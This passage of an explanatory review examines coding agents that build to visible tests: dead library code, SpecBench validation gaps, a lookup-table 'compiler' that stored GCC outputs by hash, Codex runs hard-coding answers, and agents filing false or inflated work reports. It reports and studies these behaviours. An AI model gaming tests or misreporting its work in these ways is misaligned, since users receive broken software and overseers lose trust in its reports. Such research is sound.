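Five of the six runs without the warning had a dead or missing part, compared with two of the six runs with it. If the warning made no difference, the seven affected runs would be split at least this unevenly about 24 per cent of the time by chance. GPT had five of the affected runs and Claude had two, so the conclusion that GPT is worse calls for the same caution.

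The prompt without the warning also spells out the test loop step by step, makes passing the tests part of the stopping rule, and leaves out advice to follow Angular conventions. Any of these differences could have affected the result. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the contrast between having tests and not having them. The experiment does show that the warning isn't a reliable safeguard, since both GPT runs that received it and used the tests left selection, sorting and resizing dead.

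### Dishonest or just unaware?

Ma and colleagues consider two explanations of the agents' behaviour. On the integrity reading, an agent knows that the tests only stand in for the library, and it satisfies them without building the library properly. On the competence reading, the agent does not realise that the demo is supposed to use the library, or that its own product falls short. Their paper attributes the failure in one place to what a fair suite leaves unconstrained, and says it is not a case of gaming a proxy, but elsewhere it describes the integrity reading as gaming what the agent knows is a proxy.

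The integrity reading draws on the agents' working notes, such as the remark about implementing only observable behaviour. That remark suggests the agent had some idea of the difference between the tests and the task. But in a Claude run, the agent wrote similar notes, planning to match its stories to the test names and looking for "the minimum implementation needed", yet all four parts of its library were in use at the end. Notes that focus on the tests are therefore a poor guide to what the agent will deliver. They are also incomplete, because the model providers encrypt the full reasoning.

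Ma and colleagues support the competence reading with the agents' hand-over messages. The agent that wrote the single file reported that it had built standalone table parts with sorting, selection and resizing. Another GPT agent listed its selection, sorting and sizing services, which existed but were not used by any story. They infer that the agents did not see the gap. However, an agent that wanted to hide a shortcut could have written the same messages, so the messages alone are not conclusive.

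Misleading reports are also common in ordinary programming work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' own records. In 37 per cent of them, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported. In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, 69 per cent overstated the success of the work. One agent tried to restore a database's missing tables and reported that it had. The report was false because of a simple mistake in its new routine, which discarded every command because each began with a comment.

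Disconnected code also turns up when there is no test suite. In March 2026, Anthropic described how a single agent, given a one-sentence request, built a program for making video games. The characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls, because the code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game. When Anthropic used Claude as a tester, it sometimes found real faults and then justified approving the work anyway. Several rounds of changes to its instructions made it a much better tester, though it still missed some faults.

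This evidence favours the competence reading for most of the runs, since agents produce disconnected code and inflated reports even when they have nothing to gain from a test. The GPT run that set out to build only what the harness could observe is the best candidate for the integrity reading. The customer gets a library of dead code in both cases, but the remedy differs. An agent that doesn't notice the gap may need only a check that points it out, whereas one that knowingly builds for the check may find a way to satisfy the new check too.

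### Checking work as a user would

Ma and colleagues attribute both the incomplete libraries and the dead ones to a lack of "validation self-awareness", the habit of choosing a check that suits the product and running it without being told. For a web component, that means opening it in a browser and using it. They found that no agent did this unprompted in any of the 18 runs.

One Claude agent without the test suite considered testing its library in a headless browser, but decided that its unit tests and a correctly displayed page were enough. Its library scored 189, the best result without the suite. Most of the 33 tests it failed covered interactions that unit tests could not reach.

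Ma and colleagues conclude that the agents were able to validate their work but not disposed to, because an agent that runs a suite 114 times can plainly validate. But running a suite that somebody else wrote is much easier than writing a good one. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, suggests that ability is also a problem, because the agents tested their work but often missed faults that hidden tests caught. When an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, the hidden tests passed only 52.7 per cent of the time. After a stage that had failed, the figure was 24.5 per cent.

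The habit also varies between models. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its program's demo in every trial, GPT-5 in 53 per cent of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20 per cent. Running a demo script is a simpler check than using a table in a browser, but these rates differ too much to generalise safely from two agents.

Ma and colleagues make no claim about how common building to the test is. Their ablation shows convincingly that it happens, but three runs per agent and condition on a single task are not enough to estimate a rate. Related failures occurred in *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build AI agents to a customer's requirements. They fitted their products to the visible cases and delivered software that looked complete but did not work. SpecBench covers a wider range of tasks, but it does not check whether the requested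 product is the one in use. Finding out how often agents leave a requested library unused would take the same kind of audit on many more projects.

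## Do programs that pass every visible test work when features are combined?

Programs that pass every visible test often fail when features are combined, and the worst failures are in the larger programs. Most of the evidence comes from SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI published in May 2026. SpecBench compares results on visible and held-out tests across 30 tasks, while Ma and colleagues examined one product closely.

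### Thirty tasks with two suites each

Each task has a written specification, visible tests of single features, and held-out tests that combine those features. In the C compiler task, one visible test might cover loops and another structs, which are records that group several values. A held-out test might read a value from a struct inside a loop while doing arithmetic on memory addresses.

The tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating system kernel. Zhao and colleagues measure a task's size by the length of its reference program:

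| Task | Language | Reference program (lines) | Visible tests | Held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON parser | Python | 1,500 | 45 | 178 |
| Shell interpreter | C | 14,000 | 41 | 110 |
| SQL database | C | 30,000 | 15 | 11 |
| C compiler | C | 50,000 | 46 | 299 |
| Operating system kernel | C | 110,000 | 36 | 38 |

SpecBench tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with other models, for a total of about 2,000 runs. A program that passes every visible test and 80 per cent of the held-out ones has a validation gap of 20 percentage points. But a small gap can also mean that the program barely works. Some of the C compilers that agents built did not work at all and had a gap of zero, while the median gap on that task was 55 points. Similarly, a program that passes 60 per cent of the visible tests and 50 per cent of the held-out ones has a gap of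 only 10 points, even though it does worse on both sets of tests than the program with the 20-point gap. The gap is therefore most informative when agents pass nearly all the visible tests, as the leading agents did.

### A database with no shared list of columns

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. On the SQL database task, one program passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues found in its code a separate handler for each of four parts of the language: SELECT, JOIN, GROUP BY and HAVING. Each handler worked on its own, but the handlers shared no record of which columns a query could use or what the query called them.

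A query of the kind that failed might ask which cities have more than ten employees:

```sql
SELECT d.city, COUNT(*)
FROM employees AS e
JOIN departments AS d ON e.dept_id = d.id
GROUP BY d.city
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

JOIN attaches each employee's row to their department's row. GROUP BY then groups the joined rows by city, HAVING keeps the groups with more than ten rows, and SELECT determines what to display.

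A visible test of JOIN might list employees next to their cities, which the JOIN handler can do by reading both tables and matching the rows. A visible test of GROUP BY might count employees by department number. Department number is a column of the employees table, so the GROUP BY handler can pass by looking up column names in that table alone.

When one query uses both JOIN and GROUP BY, the GROUP BY handler searches the columns of the employees table for `d.city` and doesn't find it, because the column came from the join and only the JOIN handler maps `d` to departments. The query fails even though the program can join tables and group rows separately.

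A mature database keeps combined features working by passing a single table from one clause to the next. According to PostgreSQL's *Table Expressions*, FROM and JOIN first produce a virtual table, which WHERE, GROUP BY and HAVING then transform in turn. Grouping therefore works the same way whether the columns came from one stored table or several.

Names also need a shared record. Once a query gives the departments table the alias `d`, the rest of the query can't use the original name, and separate handlers would each have to implement that rule. PostgreSQL's *The Query Tree* describes a "range table", which lists every table in the query and the name the query gives it. Each column reference points to an entry in that list. The agent's program had no equivalent list.

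An agent could fix the failed query by making the GROUP BY handler search the departments table too. But HAVING can also refer to joined columns, and so can ORDER BY, which sorts the results. Each would need its own fix, much as each new discount combination needed its own branch in the shop program.

The held-out suite for this task has only 11 tests, so a 35 per cent pass rate is about four passes and seven failures. A single missing list could conceivably account for all seven, so the 65-point gap does not mean that two-thirds of the database was broken. This program was also a bad case, since the baseline gap for the task was 35 points.

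### Size, or fewer tests per line?

Larger tasks had larger gaps, at least among the worst runs. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line in which the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of results exceed, rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size (their abstract gives 28). On that line, moving from the JSON parser to the kernel would add about 50 points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those above 25,000. A 100-point gap means that at least one program passed every visible test and no held-out test.

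The line's R² is 0.21, so size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and the line would be a poor predictor of the gap for any particular program. The line also describes the bad results, so the typical gap may grow more slowly.

Several other things change along with size. The JSON parser has one visible test for every 33 lines of its reference program, but the kernel has one for about every 3,000, so an agent building the kernel gets far less guidance per line. Seven of the nine tasks in the smallest group use Python, while the nine largest all use C or Go. Each step of an agent's work was limited to ten minutes, or twenty on compiler tasks, so a step on the kernel got no more time than a step on the parser.

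SpecBench is meant partly to capture the lack of tests, since feature combinations grow faster than the tests in ordinary projects too. But if test density is the cause, a large program with a dense suite might have a small gap. Comparing sparse and dense suites for the same program would show how much of the slope is due to size itself.

### Stronger models have smaller gaps

Zhao and colleagues also divided the models into a stronger and a weaker group by their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real repairs to existing software. The two groups had similar pass rates on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the held-out tests.

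They then sorted the generated programs into four categories: genuine solutions, feature isolation, edge-case gaps and deliberate exploits. A program with an edge-case gap has a broadly right design but mishandles some unusual input. Deliberate exploits, such as the C "compiler" that was really a lookup table, were rare. Feature isolation and edge-case gaps were much more common, and the weaker models produced more feature isolation and fewer genuine solutions.

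This pattern suggests that much of the gap comes from limited ability, since a model that can't design a shared column list will write separate handlers even if it isn't gaming the tests. Outright exploits may follow a different trend. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, compared scores on SWE-bench Pro under a standard test set-up and a stricter one. The difference was under 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, but 14.1 points for the newer Opus 4.8 and 20.7 points for Cursor's Composer 2.5. GPT models did not show the same increase. A more capable model could therefore build better shared structure and still exploit loopholes more often.

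*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes exploiting visible tests from neglecting qualities that nobody measures, and does not infer a general effect of model scale from reward-hacking rates. SpecBench's result likewise shows only that, on these 30 tasks, models that were better at repairing software left smaller gaps.

A fixed set of tasks can also make progress look more complete than it is. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark built from programming-contest problems, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that reward hacking fell as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable, but they warn that it may now occur on harder tasks instead. Similarly, a stronger model might have no gap on a 10,000-line program and a large one on a program ten times that size.

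Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models than those in SpecBench, so its percentages are out of date for current agents. Claude Opus 4.8 still had the underlying problem, however. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had that model rebuild ten Linux utilities from their documentation. Its agents turned each manual into a checklist, wrote tests for every item, and implemented the items one at a time until the tests passed.

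One utility was make, which builds software by working out which files need processing and running the necessary commands. The new version passed all the agent-written tests and more than 20 rounds of audit by separate agents, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues then used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages. This exposed missing and incomplete features, which took about another week to implement and debug.

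A fault in less, a program for reading text one screen at a time, looks more like the missing column list. Several options needed incremental scrolling. The written design included this requirement, but the agents never built the feature, so the program accepted those options and ignored them. In all, eleven options in less still had no effect after four audits, even though the program passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests.

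These agents wrote their own tests, and Shafique and colleagues did not measure a validation gap, so the study cannot show whether Opus 4.8 would do better than Opus 4.6 on SpecBench. The designs were not all poor, since the new version of tnftp, a file-transfer program, was more modular than the human-written original. When the researchers fed random input to all ten utilities, the AI-written versions were typically at least as reliable as the originals.

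### Hidden tests or harder tests?

Unlike the visible tests, SpecBench's held-out tests combine features, and the agent can't see their results. A program might fail them because the agent fitted its code to the visible tests, or because combined features are harder to get right. The gap between visible and held-out scores includes both effects.

Suppose a program passes every visible test, but each of its features works on only 90 per cent of other inputs. It would score 90 per cent on hidden tests that each use one feature. On hidden tests that each use four, it would score 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, if the features failed independently. That is 34 points below its score on the visible tests. Only 10 of those points would come from doing worse on hidden tests than on similar visible ones. The other 24 would be lost because each test passes only if all four features work, even though the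 features never interfere with each other.

A third suite, with hidden tests of single features, would separate the two effects. Gabor and colleagues did something similar. They hid a random 30 per cent of each problem's tests, at most ten per problem, so the hidden tests were about as hard as the visible ones. They ran Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, with models from 2025, on 145 problems whose tests accepted any correct answer. By their figures, 276 programs passed every visible test, and only 9 of those failed a hidden one.

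Their review classed four of the nine as honest attempts, two as reward hacking and three as heuristics, meaning code that suits many inputs without solving the general problem. Three other heuristic programs passed the hidden tests as well. So even matched hidden tests missed some faulty approaches and didn't separate reward hacking from honest attempts. Contest problems are also far smaller than SpecBench's tasks, so the rate of 9 in 276 can't simply be subtracted from a SpecBench gap.

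EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports the same difficulty during training. The group rewarded models for passing deliberately weak checkers and compared the results with those from a secure checker. Many apparent hacks were honest attempts whose bugs the weak checker had missed.

Fitting to visible cases can still be a serious problem by itself. SpecBench's appendix includes an earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which agents tried to improve programs for ten optimisation problems, such as scheduling and packing. The agents could see their scores on a limited set of cases, and the final evaluation used a larger hidden set. In 46.8 per cent of the evaluations, the visible score improved but the hidden score didn't.

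In the same study, agents also tried to speed up small routines that run on graphics processors. The hidden evaluation put each routine into a complete AI model and measured how fast that model trained. In 73.8 per cent of evaluations, either the routine ran faster alone but didn't speed up training, or the full evaluation failed. The higher figure is consistent with the idea that combining code makes the problem worse, but the two sets of tasks differ in many other ways.

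That study counted an optimisation as reward hacking only if the visible score rose and the hidden score did not. SpecBench is less strict and counts any positive gap between the two scores. Under the earlier rule, a program that improved on both would not count, even if its gap widened.

Zhao and colleagues don't claim that agents intend most of these failures, and they say the SQL program was not deliberate reward hacking. Their disagreement with a sceptic is therefore partly about the term "reward hacking", but it is still unclear whether the same agents would have built separate handlers without any visible tests.

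Work on other kinds of task suggests that programs that pass every visible test might still fail when features are combined. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that, on tasks that none of its models completed, the common difficulty was keeping shared state consistent across components. In 75.3 per cent of all failed runs, the agent had skipped a relevant check of what the user would do, or had checked a substitute, such as an internal helper function. For example, an agent might test a new routine for merging data while the live program still used the old one.

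In the SQL task, the gap shrank once agents could see tests of combined features, which is some evidence that the visible suite tested too little. The gap Zhao and colleagues report therefore probably reflects both the agents' limited ability and an inadequate suite, in proportions that vary by task. Without further evidence in the code, it is only weak evidence of gaming.

### Why someone has to read the code

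*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), a study of agents that invent missing software packages, points out that SpecBench's gap measures a difference in test results, whereas other benchmarks check directly for stored answers or altered tests. So a large gap shows that a program does worse on the held-out tests, but those failures may have little to do with its architecture.

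The C compiler task shows how large that effect could be. Of its 299 held-out tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The visible tests cover individual features of valid programs. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but accepted all the invalid ones would have a gap of 20 points, caused by missing checks rather than by errors in combining features. Most of the gap for Claude's C Compiler, a much larger project built under human supervision, comes from such tests.

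A program with poor architecture can also do as well on held-out tests as on visible ones. For example, the version of the shop program with copied rates would pass any held-out test of the current requirements.

The evidence about the SQL database's architecture therefore comes from reading its code, which shows that one specific failure happens because there is no shared column list. The broader claim that feature isolation is common depends on how Zhao and colleagues sorted the other programs. That sorting requires judgement, because a query could fail on a joined column either because the program lacks a shared design or because a sound design contains a small mistake. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that studies of reward hacking state their rule for what counts as an exploit, and a similar rule for what counts as feature isolation would help here.

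A researcher could test this judgement further by adding a shared column list to the SQL database, connecting the four handlers to it, and rerunning the held-out tests. If most of the seven failures disappeared, the missing list caused them, but if they remained, the handlers have faults of their own. This would reverse the method of Ma and colleagues, who disabled parts of a library to see whether anything depended on them.

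## Does a longer search make the problem worse?

An agent that keeps working on the SQL database may eventually give its handlers a shared list of columns, or it may find another way to pass the visible tests. Which version the user receives depends partly on the outer loop, which restarts the agent and decides what it edits next. In studies of longer searches, scores on the visible tests rise, but performance in real use improves only sometimes. The number of steps seems to matter less than what the loop selects for.

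### Three ways to run the outer loop

Zhao and colleagues tested three outer loops on SpecBench. In each, an agent such as Codex edits a complete program at every step.

| Loop | What the next step edits | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The latest program | The latest program |
| Autoresearch | The best scorer so far | The best scorer so far |
| AIDE | Usually the best scorer on any branch | The best scorer on any branch |

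Linear is the Ralph loop with a fixed number of steps. It never compares two programs, so selection happens only within a step, when the agent reads the test results and decides which edits to keep. If the last step breaks something, the user gets the broken version.

Autoresearch, named after a project by Karpathy (2026), adds a comparison after each step. In that project, an agent changes the script that trains a small language model, trains for five minutes, and keeps or discards the change depending on whether the result improved. It can try about 100 changes overnight. The comparison prevents a bad step from lowering the score for long, but a strict version of the rule also discards any change that leaves the score the same.

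AIDE (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of programs. It starts with several independent drafts, then usually makes one small change at a time to the highest-scoring program that runs. It also makes a limited number of attempts to repair broken programs. When the steps run out, it returns the highest-scoring program in the tree. AIDE therefore uses the score both to choose which program to change next and to choose which one to return. It can try different designs in the separate drafts, but it writes them at the start and compares them only by score.

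*FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on machine-learning research tasks and found that a simple loop that always built on its best result nearly matched the best tree search. The simple loop tended to do better where improvements were plentiful, and branching helped more where they were rare.

### How a lookup table beat a compiler

On SpecBench's C compiler task, one run of AIDE with Codex produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, the agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard C compiler already installed on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the source code it receives, looks it up in the table, and produces a program that prints the stored output.

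The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, because it had no entry for any program outside the visible suite. AIDE returned the table as its result.

AIDE returns the program with the highest visible score, so once the table existed, AIDE would return it unless another program scored at least as well. The table scored 97 and the real compiler scored 53. AIDE does not consider a program's length, design or ability to compile anything new. The compiler was also unlikely to make up the 44 points, because AIDE normally improves the best scorer and would now use steps on the table that might have extended the compiler.

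Autoresearch would have kept the same program, since it also keeps whichever one scores higher. Linear would have passed the table to the next step without any comparison, and the user would have received whatever the last step produced. If the final program had been selected by held-out score, the compiler would have won by 43 to 0.

An agent had to propose the table before the selection rule could keep it, and Zhao and colleagues found that such deliberate exploits were rare. But a loop that keeps the best scorer needs to find an exploit only once. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of producing one, the chance of finding at least one is about 10 per cent in a search of 10 steps and 63 per cent in a search of 100. This may not matter on an easy task, because a program without exploits passes every test early and an exploit can only tie with it. On a task as hard as a C compiler, such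 a program may fail many tests for the whole search, which leaves room for an exploit to outscore it.

Evolved code can also exploit a test by accident. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), a language model evolved rules for shrinking the cache in which another model stores what it has processed. In two of the four runs in an early experiment, the evolved code scored exactly as well as the full cache. It had lost the five characters that limited the selection to the most useful entries, so it kept every entry. In a later, larger run, the researchers discarded the program from iteration 1264 as reward hacking and reported the one from iteration 1073 instead.

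### The gap from step to step

Zhao and colleagues measured the validation gap at every step of the search, using the average of the middle half of runs for the typical case and the 90th percentile for the bad ones. The typical gap never closed for any agent, which suggests that more time alone doesn't turn brittle programs into coherent ones. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps than OpenCode, but their gaps clearly grew late in the search. The 90th-percentile gap persisted throughout and often grew.

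The typical gap also grew late in the search under AIDE and Linear, but it stayed flatter under Autoresearch. This is probably because Autoresearch stops changing a program once it passes every visible test, since no later version can score higher. Linear keeps replacing the program at every step, even when the visible tests can no longer show whether a change helped.

However, a flat gap can still be large. With Codex, Autoresearch produced the largest gap of the three loops, while AIDE produced the best held-out score. With OpenCode, by contrast, AIDE produced the largest gap, and the other two loops produced better held-out scores. With Claude Code, the choice of loop hardly affected the gap, which was between 43 and 48 points under all three.

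Zhao and colleagues suggest that keeping the highest-scoring program can lock in one fitted to the visible tests, and that branching can find either a better design or a more brittle one. These explanations are plausible, but they would fit almost any ranking of the loops. OpenCode also ran different models from the other two agents, so its pattern may come from the models. The evidence is stronger that the choice of loop affected the gap less than the model's ability did.

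The gap between the visible and held-out scores can widen while a program improves, if the visible score rises faster. It can also widen because the program gets worse, as it did when the lookup table replaced the real compiler. Zhao and colleagues plotted the gap over the search but not the held-out score, so their curves don't show whether the programs were improving or getting worse.

### Faster routines that don't speed up training

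*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which the group later included in SpecBench's appendix, tested more directly whether the real result had improved at all. It studied graphics routines and optimisation problems, using a 100-step tree search with three models and repeating each run three times.

The 43 graphics routines, known as kernels, came from the benchmark Kernel-Bench, and a real improvement meant that a complete AI model trained faster. The ten optimisation problems came from ALE-Bench. The overall rates of visible gains without real ones, 73.8 and 46.8 per cent, pool five versions of the agent, four of which also reviewed their own search for signs of gaming. Without that review, the rates were:

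| Model | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

The models rank in the opposite order on the two benchmarks, so it is hard to call any of them generally more prone to the problem. The ALE-Bench rates are also imprecise because they are based on only ten tasks.

The clearest evidence that a longer search can widen the gap between visible and real improvement comes from the kernels. The share of tasks with a visible speed-up exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. The researchers read this as a sign that the search finds most of the legitimate gains early, then increasingly selects changes that improve only the visible score.

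Some of these failures probably involved kernels that really were faster, though. If a kernel takes up 2 per cent of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 1 per cent, and ordinary variation between measurements could hide that. The researchers would still count the result as reward hacking if the measured training speed did not improve. They also mention more serious failures, in which edits make a kernel work only for a narrow range of input shapes or disable gradients, the quantities a model needs to learn. Such a kernel can look fast in isolation but be useless for training.

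The study measured overfitting to a score, not damage to architecture. A kernel is a short routine with little architecture to damage, and the researchers did not examine how the programs were organised. The result supports the worry about larger programs only indirectly, by showing what happens when a long search optimises a visible measure that is narrower than the real goal.

### When more search keeps helping

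The main evidence on the other side comes from Meta. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran agents for 72 hours on 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. In one version, the agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores. Their performance peaked early and then fell slightly. The average result was at the 56.8th percentile of the competition rankings after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72.

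In the other version, the system fixed the data split in advance, hid the answers and did the scoring itself. The average result rose from the 71.8th percentile to the 76.0th over the same period. The system also chose the final program using data kept out of the search. This made little difference, though it should have helped a good deal if the search had been memorising its own data.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore attribute the earlier decline to noise. An agent that scores itself will sometimes split the data in a way that happens to give a poor program a high score, or introduce a bug that inflates the score. The search then builds on a program that is worse than its score suggests. They don't rule out that true overfitting could appear with more computing time.

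This shows that a long search need not go wrong, but it is weaker evidence about test suites. A fixed suite already gives much the same result each time, so there is little noise to remove. Meta also guided its search with a random sample from the same source as the data it used to choose the final program, whereas SpecBench's visible tests differ systematically from its held-out ones because they leave out combinations of features. More search steps can't correct for that difference, even though a steadier score can correct for noise.

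Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, found that a long search sometimes did harm and sometimes did very little on the same task. They asked Claude Code and Codex to write a program that identifies which verses of the Quran a person has recited from an error-filled transcript. Each agent had three runs. The agents could try up to 30 changes in an hour and kept only those that lowered the error score on 258 recordings. An empty program scored 2.0.

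All six runs arrived at the same general algorithm. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, with errors between 0.062 and 0.088. Codex was only modestly ahead at that point, but it kept going and ended between 0.005 and 0.010. Much of this late gain came from special cases. Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none, and one Codex program matched a single garbled transcript directly to its answer. These special cases were easy to add because the test report printed the correct answer after every miss.

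For a second experiment, the researchers held back 107 of the recordings, told the agents so, removed the answers from the test report and isolated the runs from one another. Codex stopped hard-coding verses. Two of its runs lasted 20 and 22 experiments and the third only 8, which allows a rough comparison of long and short searches:

| Codex run | Error on visible recordings | Held-out error in finding and splitting verses |
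|---|---|---|
| 8 experiments | 0.045 | 0.088 |
| 20 experiments | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| 22 experiments | 0.008 | 0.079 |

The longer runs cut the visible error by more than four-fifths but barely changed the held-out error. Askarbekuly and colleagues call the extra search "wasted effort, not poison". The held-out column excludes a separate measure, the rejection of recordings that contain no recitation. On that measure, the shortest run made one serious mistake in a sample of two. Because the researchers changed four things at once, it is unclear which one stopped the memorising.

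The design of the search can matter as well as its length. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite another's code over eight days. They started from a stripped-down AIDE that always built on its best-scoring solution, and kept a rewrite only if it raised the agent's results on hidden data. All versions had the same budget for each task, so a rewrite could not win by using more resources. On kernel tasks that played no part in the selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55 to 32 per cent. The rate for their company's human-designed agent was 39 per cent. The search over rewrites was itself long, with 99 proposed, but it selected on scores that the agents being rewritten never saw.

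### Can more steps repair a design?

A longer search can improve a program. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests agents on making whole applications faster. In 19 of 31 runs that produced at least two correct versions with timings that could be compared, the last correct version was more than 5 per cent faster than the first. Progress was uneven, and agents restored or selected an earlier version in 206 of the benchmark's 480 runs. A longer search should also improve architecture when a poor design makes visible tests fail, because the agent then has a reason to change it.

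When the poor design passes the tests, the loop can prevent the agent from fixing it. Suppose an agent working on the shop program moves the three copies of the tax rates into one shared table. Every test gives the same result as before, so the score does not improve, and a strict keep-if-better rule restores the three copies. A larger redesign often breaks tests until it is finished, so the agent has to complete it in a single step, but AIDE's instructions call for one small change at a time. Linear would keep the shared table, but it would also keep a later edit that copied the rates again.

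Askarbekuly and colleagues instructed the agents to prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions. A rule like this could preserve the shared table when the alternative scores no better. It doesn't favour a simpler program that scores slightly worse, and in their first experiment the special cases did lower the error. Codex's final programs were 387 to 486 lines long, compared with 202 to 341 for Claude's.

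There is little direct evidence of how structure changes during a search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a search for better probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The search used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. An early program had a simple design, while the one from the end of the run had complicated gating and regularisation. In their usual workflow, the team also had to work out why held-out results lagged behind the score that the search was optimising. The change in design fits the idea that long searches accumulate complexity, but it is a single case, and some of the complexity may have been useful.

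A better test would grade the architecture of successive versions from the same search, alongside their visible and held-out scores. Askarbekuly and colleagues published the code from every experiment in their runs, which provides enough material for a small version of this test.

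## What does a compiler built against test suites look like inside?

Outside experts have examined the architecture of Claude's C Compiler, a large program that AI agents wrote mostly by working through tests. It translates C programs into instructions a processor can run, and Anthropic published its source code and edit history in February 2026. The experts found the overall design sound, with weaknesses mostly in areas the tests did not cover.

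### Sixteen agents and no manager

Carlini, who works at Anthropic, describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* as a test of what Claude Opus 4.6 could just barely do. He asked for an optimising compiler, written in Rust using only the standard library, that could compile the Linux kernel.

Sixteen agents worked on one shared codebase, each in a Ralph loop. An agent claimed a task, such as parsing "if" statements, by writing a small lock file, and deleted the file when it finished. No agent coordinated the others, and each usually picked the next most obvious problem. After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, they had a compiler of about 100,000 lines. It passed 99 per cent of most compiler test suites, built a bootable Linux kernel for three processor families, and compiled the game Doom.

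Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback they gave. He collected existing suites, wrote build scripts for open-source programs, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. The suite therefore grew during the project, unlike the fixed suites in SpecBench.

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. But compiling the kernel was a single task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the remainder was fine. If it broke, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. This let agents fix bugs in different files at the same time. Some pairs of files still failed together even though each file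 worked separately, and the agents needed a further search to find them.

Some agents had jobs that no failing test would have prompted. Carlini noticed that language models often reimplement what a program can already do, so he assigned one agent to merge duplicate code. Another criticised the design as a Rust developer would and made structural changes. Others worked on documentation, the compiler's speed and the efficiency of the code it produced. Carlini did not build a version without these agents, so nobody knows how much they improved the structure.

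### A textbook design from the first commit

Most compilers work in stages. The first stages split the source text into words and symbols and arrange them in a tree. The compiler converts the tree into an intermediate representation (IR), a simpler form of the program that is easier to analyse. It then improves the IR and translates it into assembly, a text version of the processor's instructions. In a C compiler built this way, every feature of the language passes through the same IR.

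Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, read the code and its history. He reports in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that the first major commit (a saved set of changes) already contained this basic architecture. The test loop therefore extended a design the model had produced almost at once. The IR uses several of LLVM's concepts, which Lattner attributes to LLVM and GCC code in the model's training data. He compares the result to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project.

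Part of the design also came from Carlini's request. He asked for support for several processors and for an IR in static single assignment form, in which each variable receives a value only once, but he did not specify how to build either.

Derek Jones, who has written industrial compilers, spent a few hours reading the compiler's code. In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, he calls it surprisingly well organised. Each of the 32 source directories has a README explaining its design, and the READMEs average 560 lines. The compiler also handled rarely used parts of C, such as complex numbers. But he found that the code uses abstraction unusually heavily, with long chains of functions that end in one that merely assigns a value.

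Jones also found that the compiler's code for common subexpression elimination, which avoids calculating the same thing twice, appeared to have no effect. The machine code from his few tests still contained the repeated calculations. This resembles the dead library code that Ma and colleagues found. A test that compares a program's output can't expose the fault, because the output is the same with or without the optimisation.

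Speed tests would have exposed more. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) used the compiler to build the database SQLite. That build gave correct results but took over two hours on a benchmark that a GCC build with optimisation turned off finished in 10 seconds. In the same comparison, Claude's compiler processed all 2,844 of the Linux kernel's C files without an error, but the final step, linking them into one program, failed. Carlini's demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker for the last two steps, which may explain why his kernel worked.

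### "Optimization toward passing tests"

Lattner found the mistakes more revealing than the overall design. He saw several choices that suggested "optimization toward passing tests" rather than building general abstractions, and he gave three groups of examples.

One group concerns the last stages of the compiler. He calls the code generator a toy, says the code generators for the different processors are poorly factored, meaning badly divided into parts, and objects that the optimiser rereads assembly text instead of working on an IR. Suppose the compiler produces these two instructions:

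```text
movq %rax, -16(%rbp)
movq -16(%rbp), %rax
```

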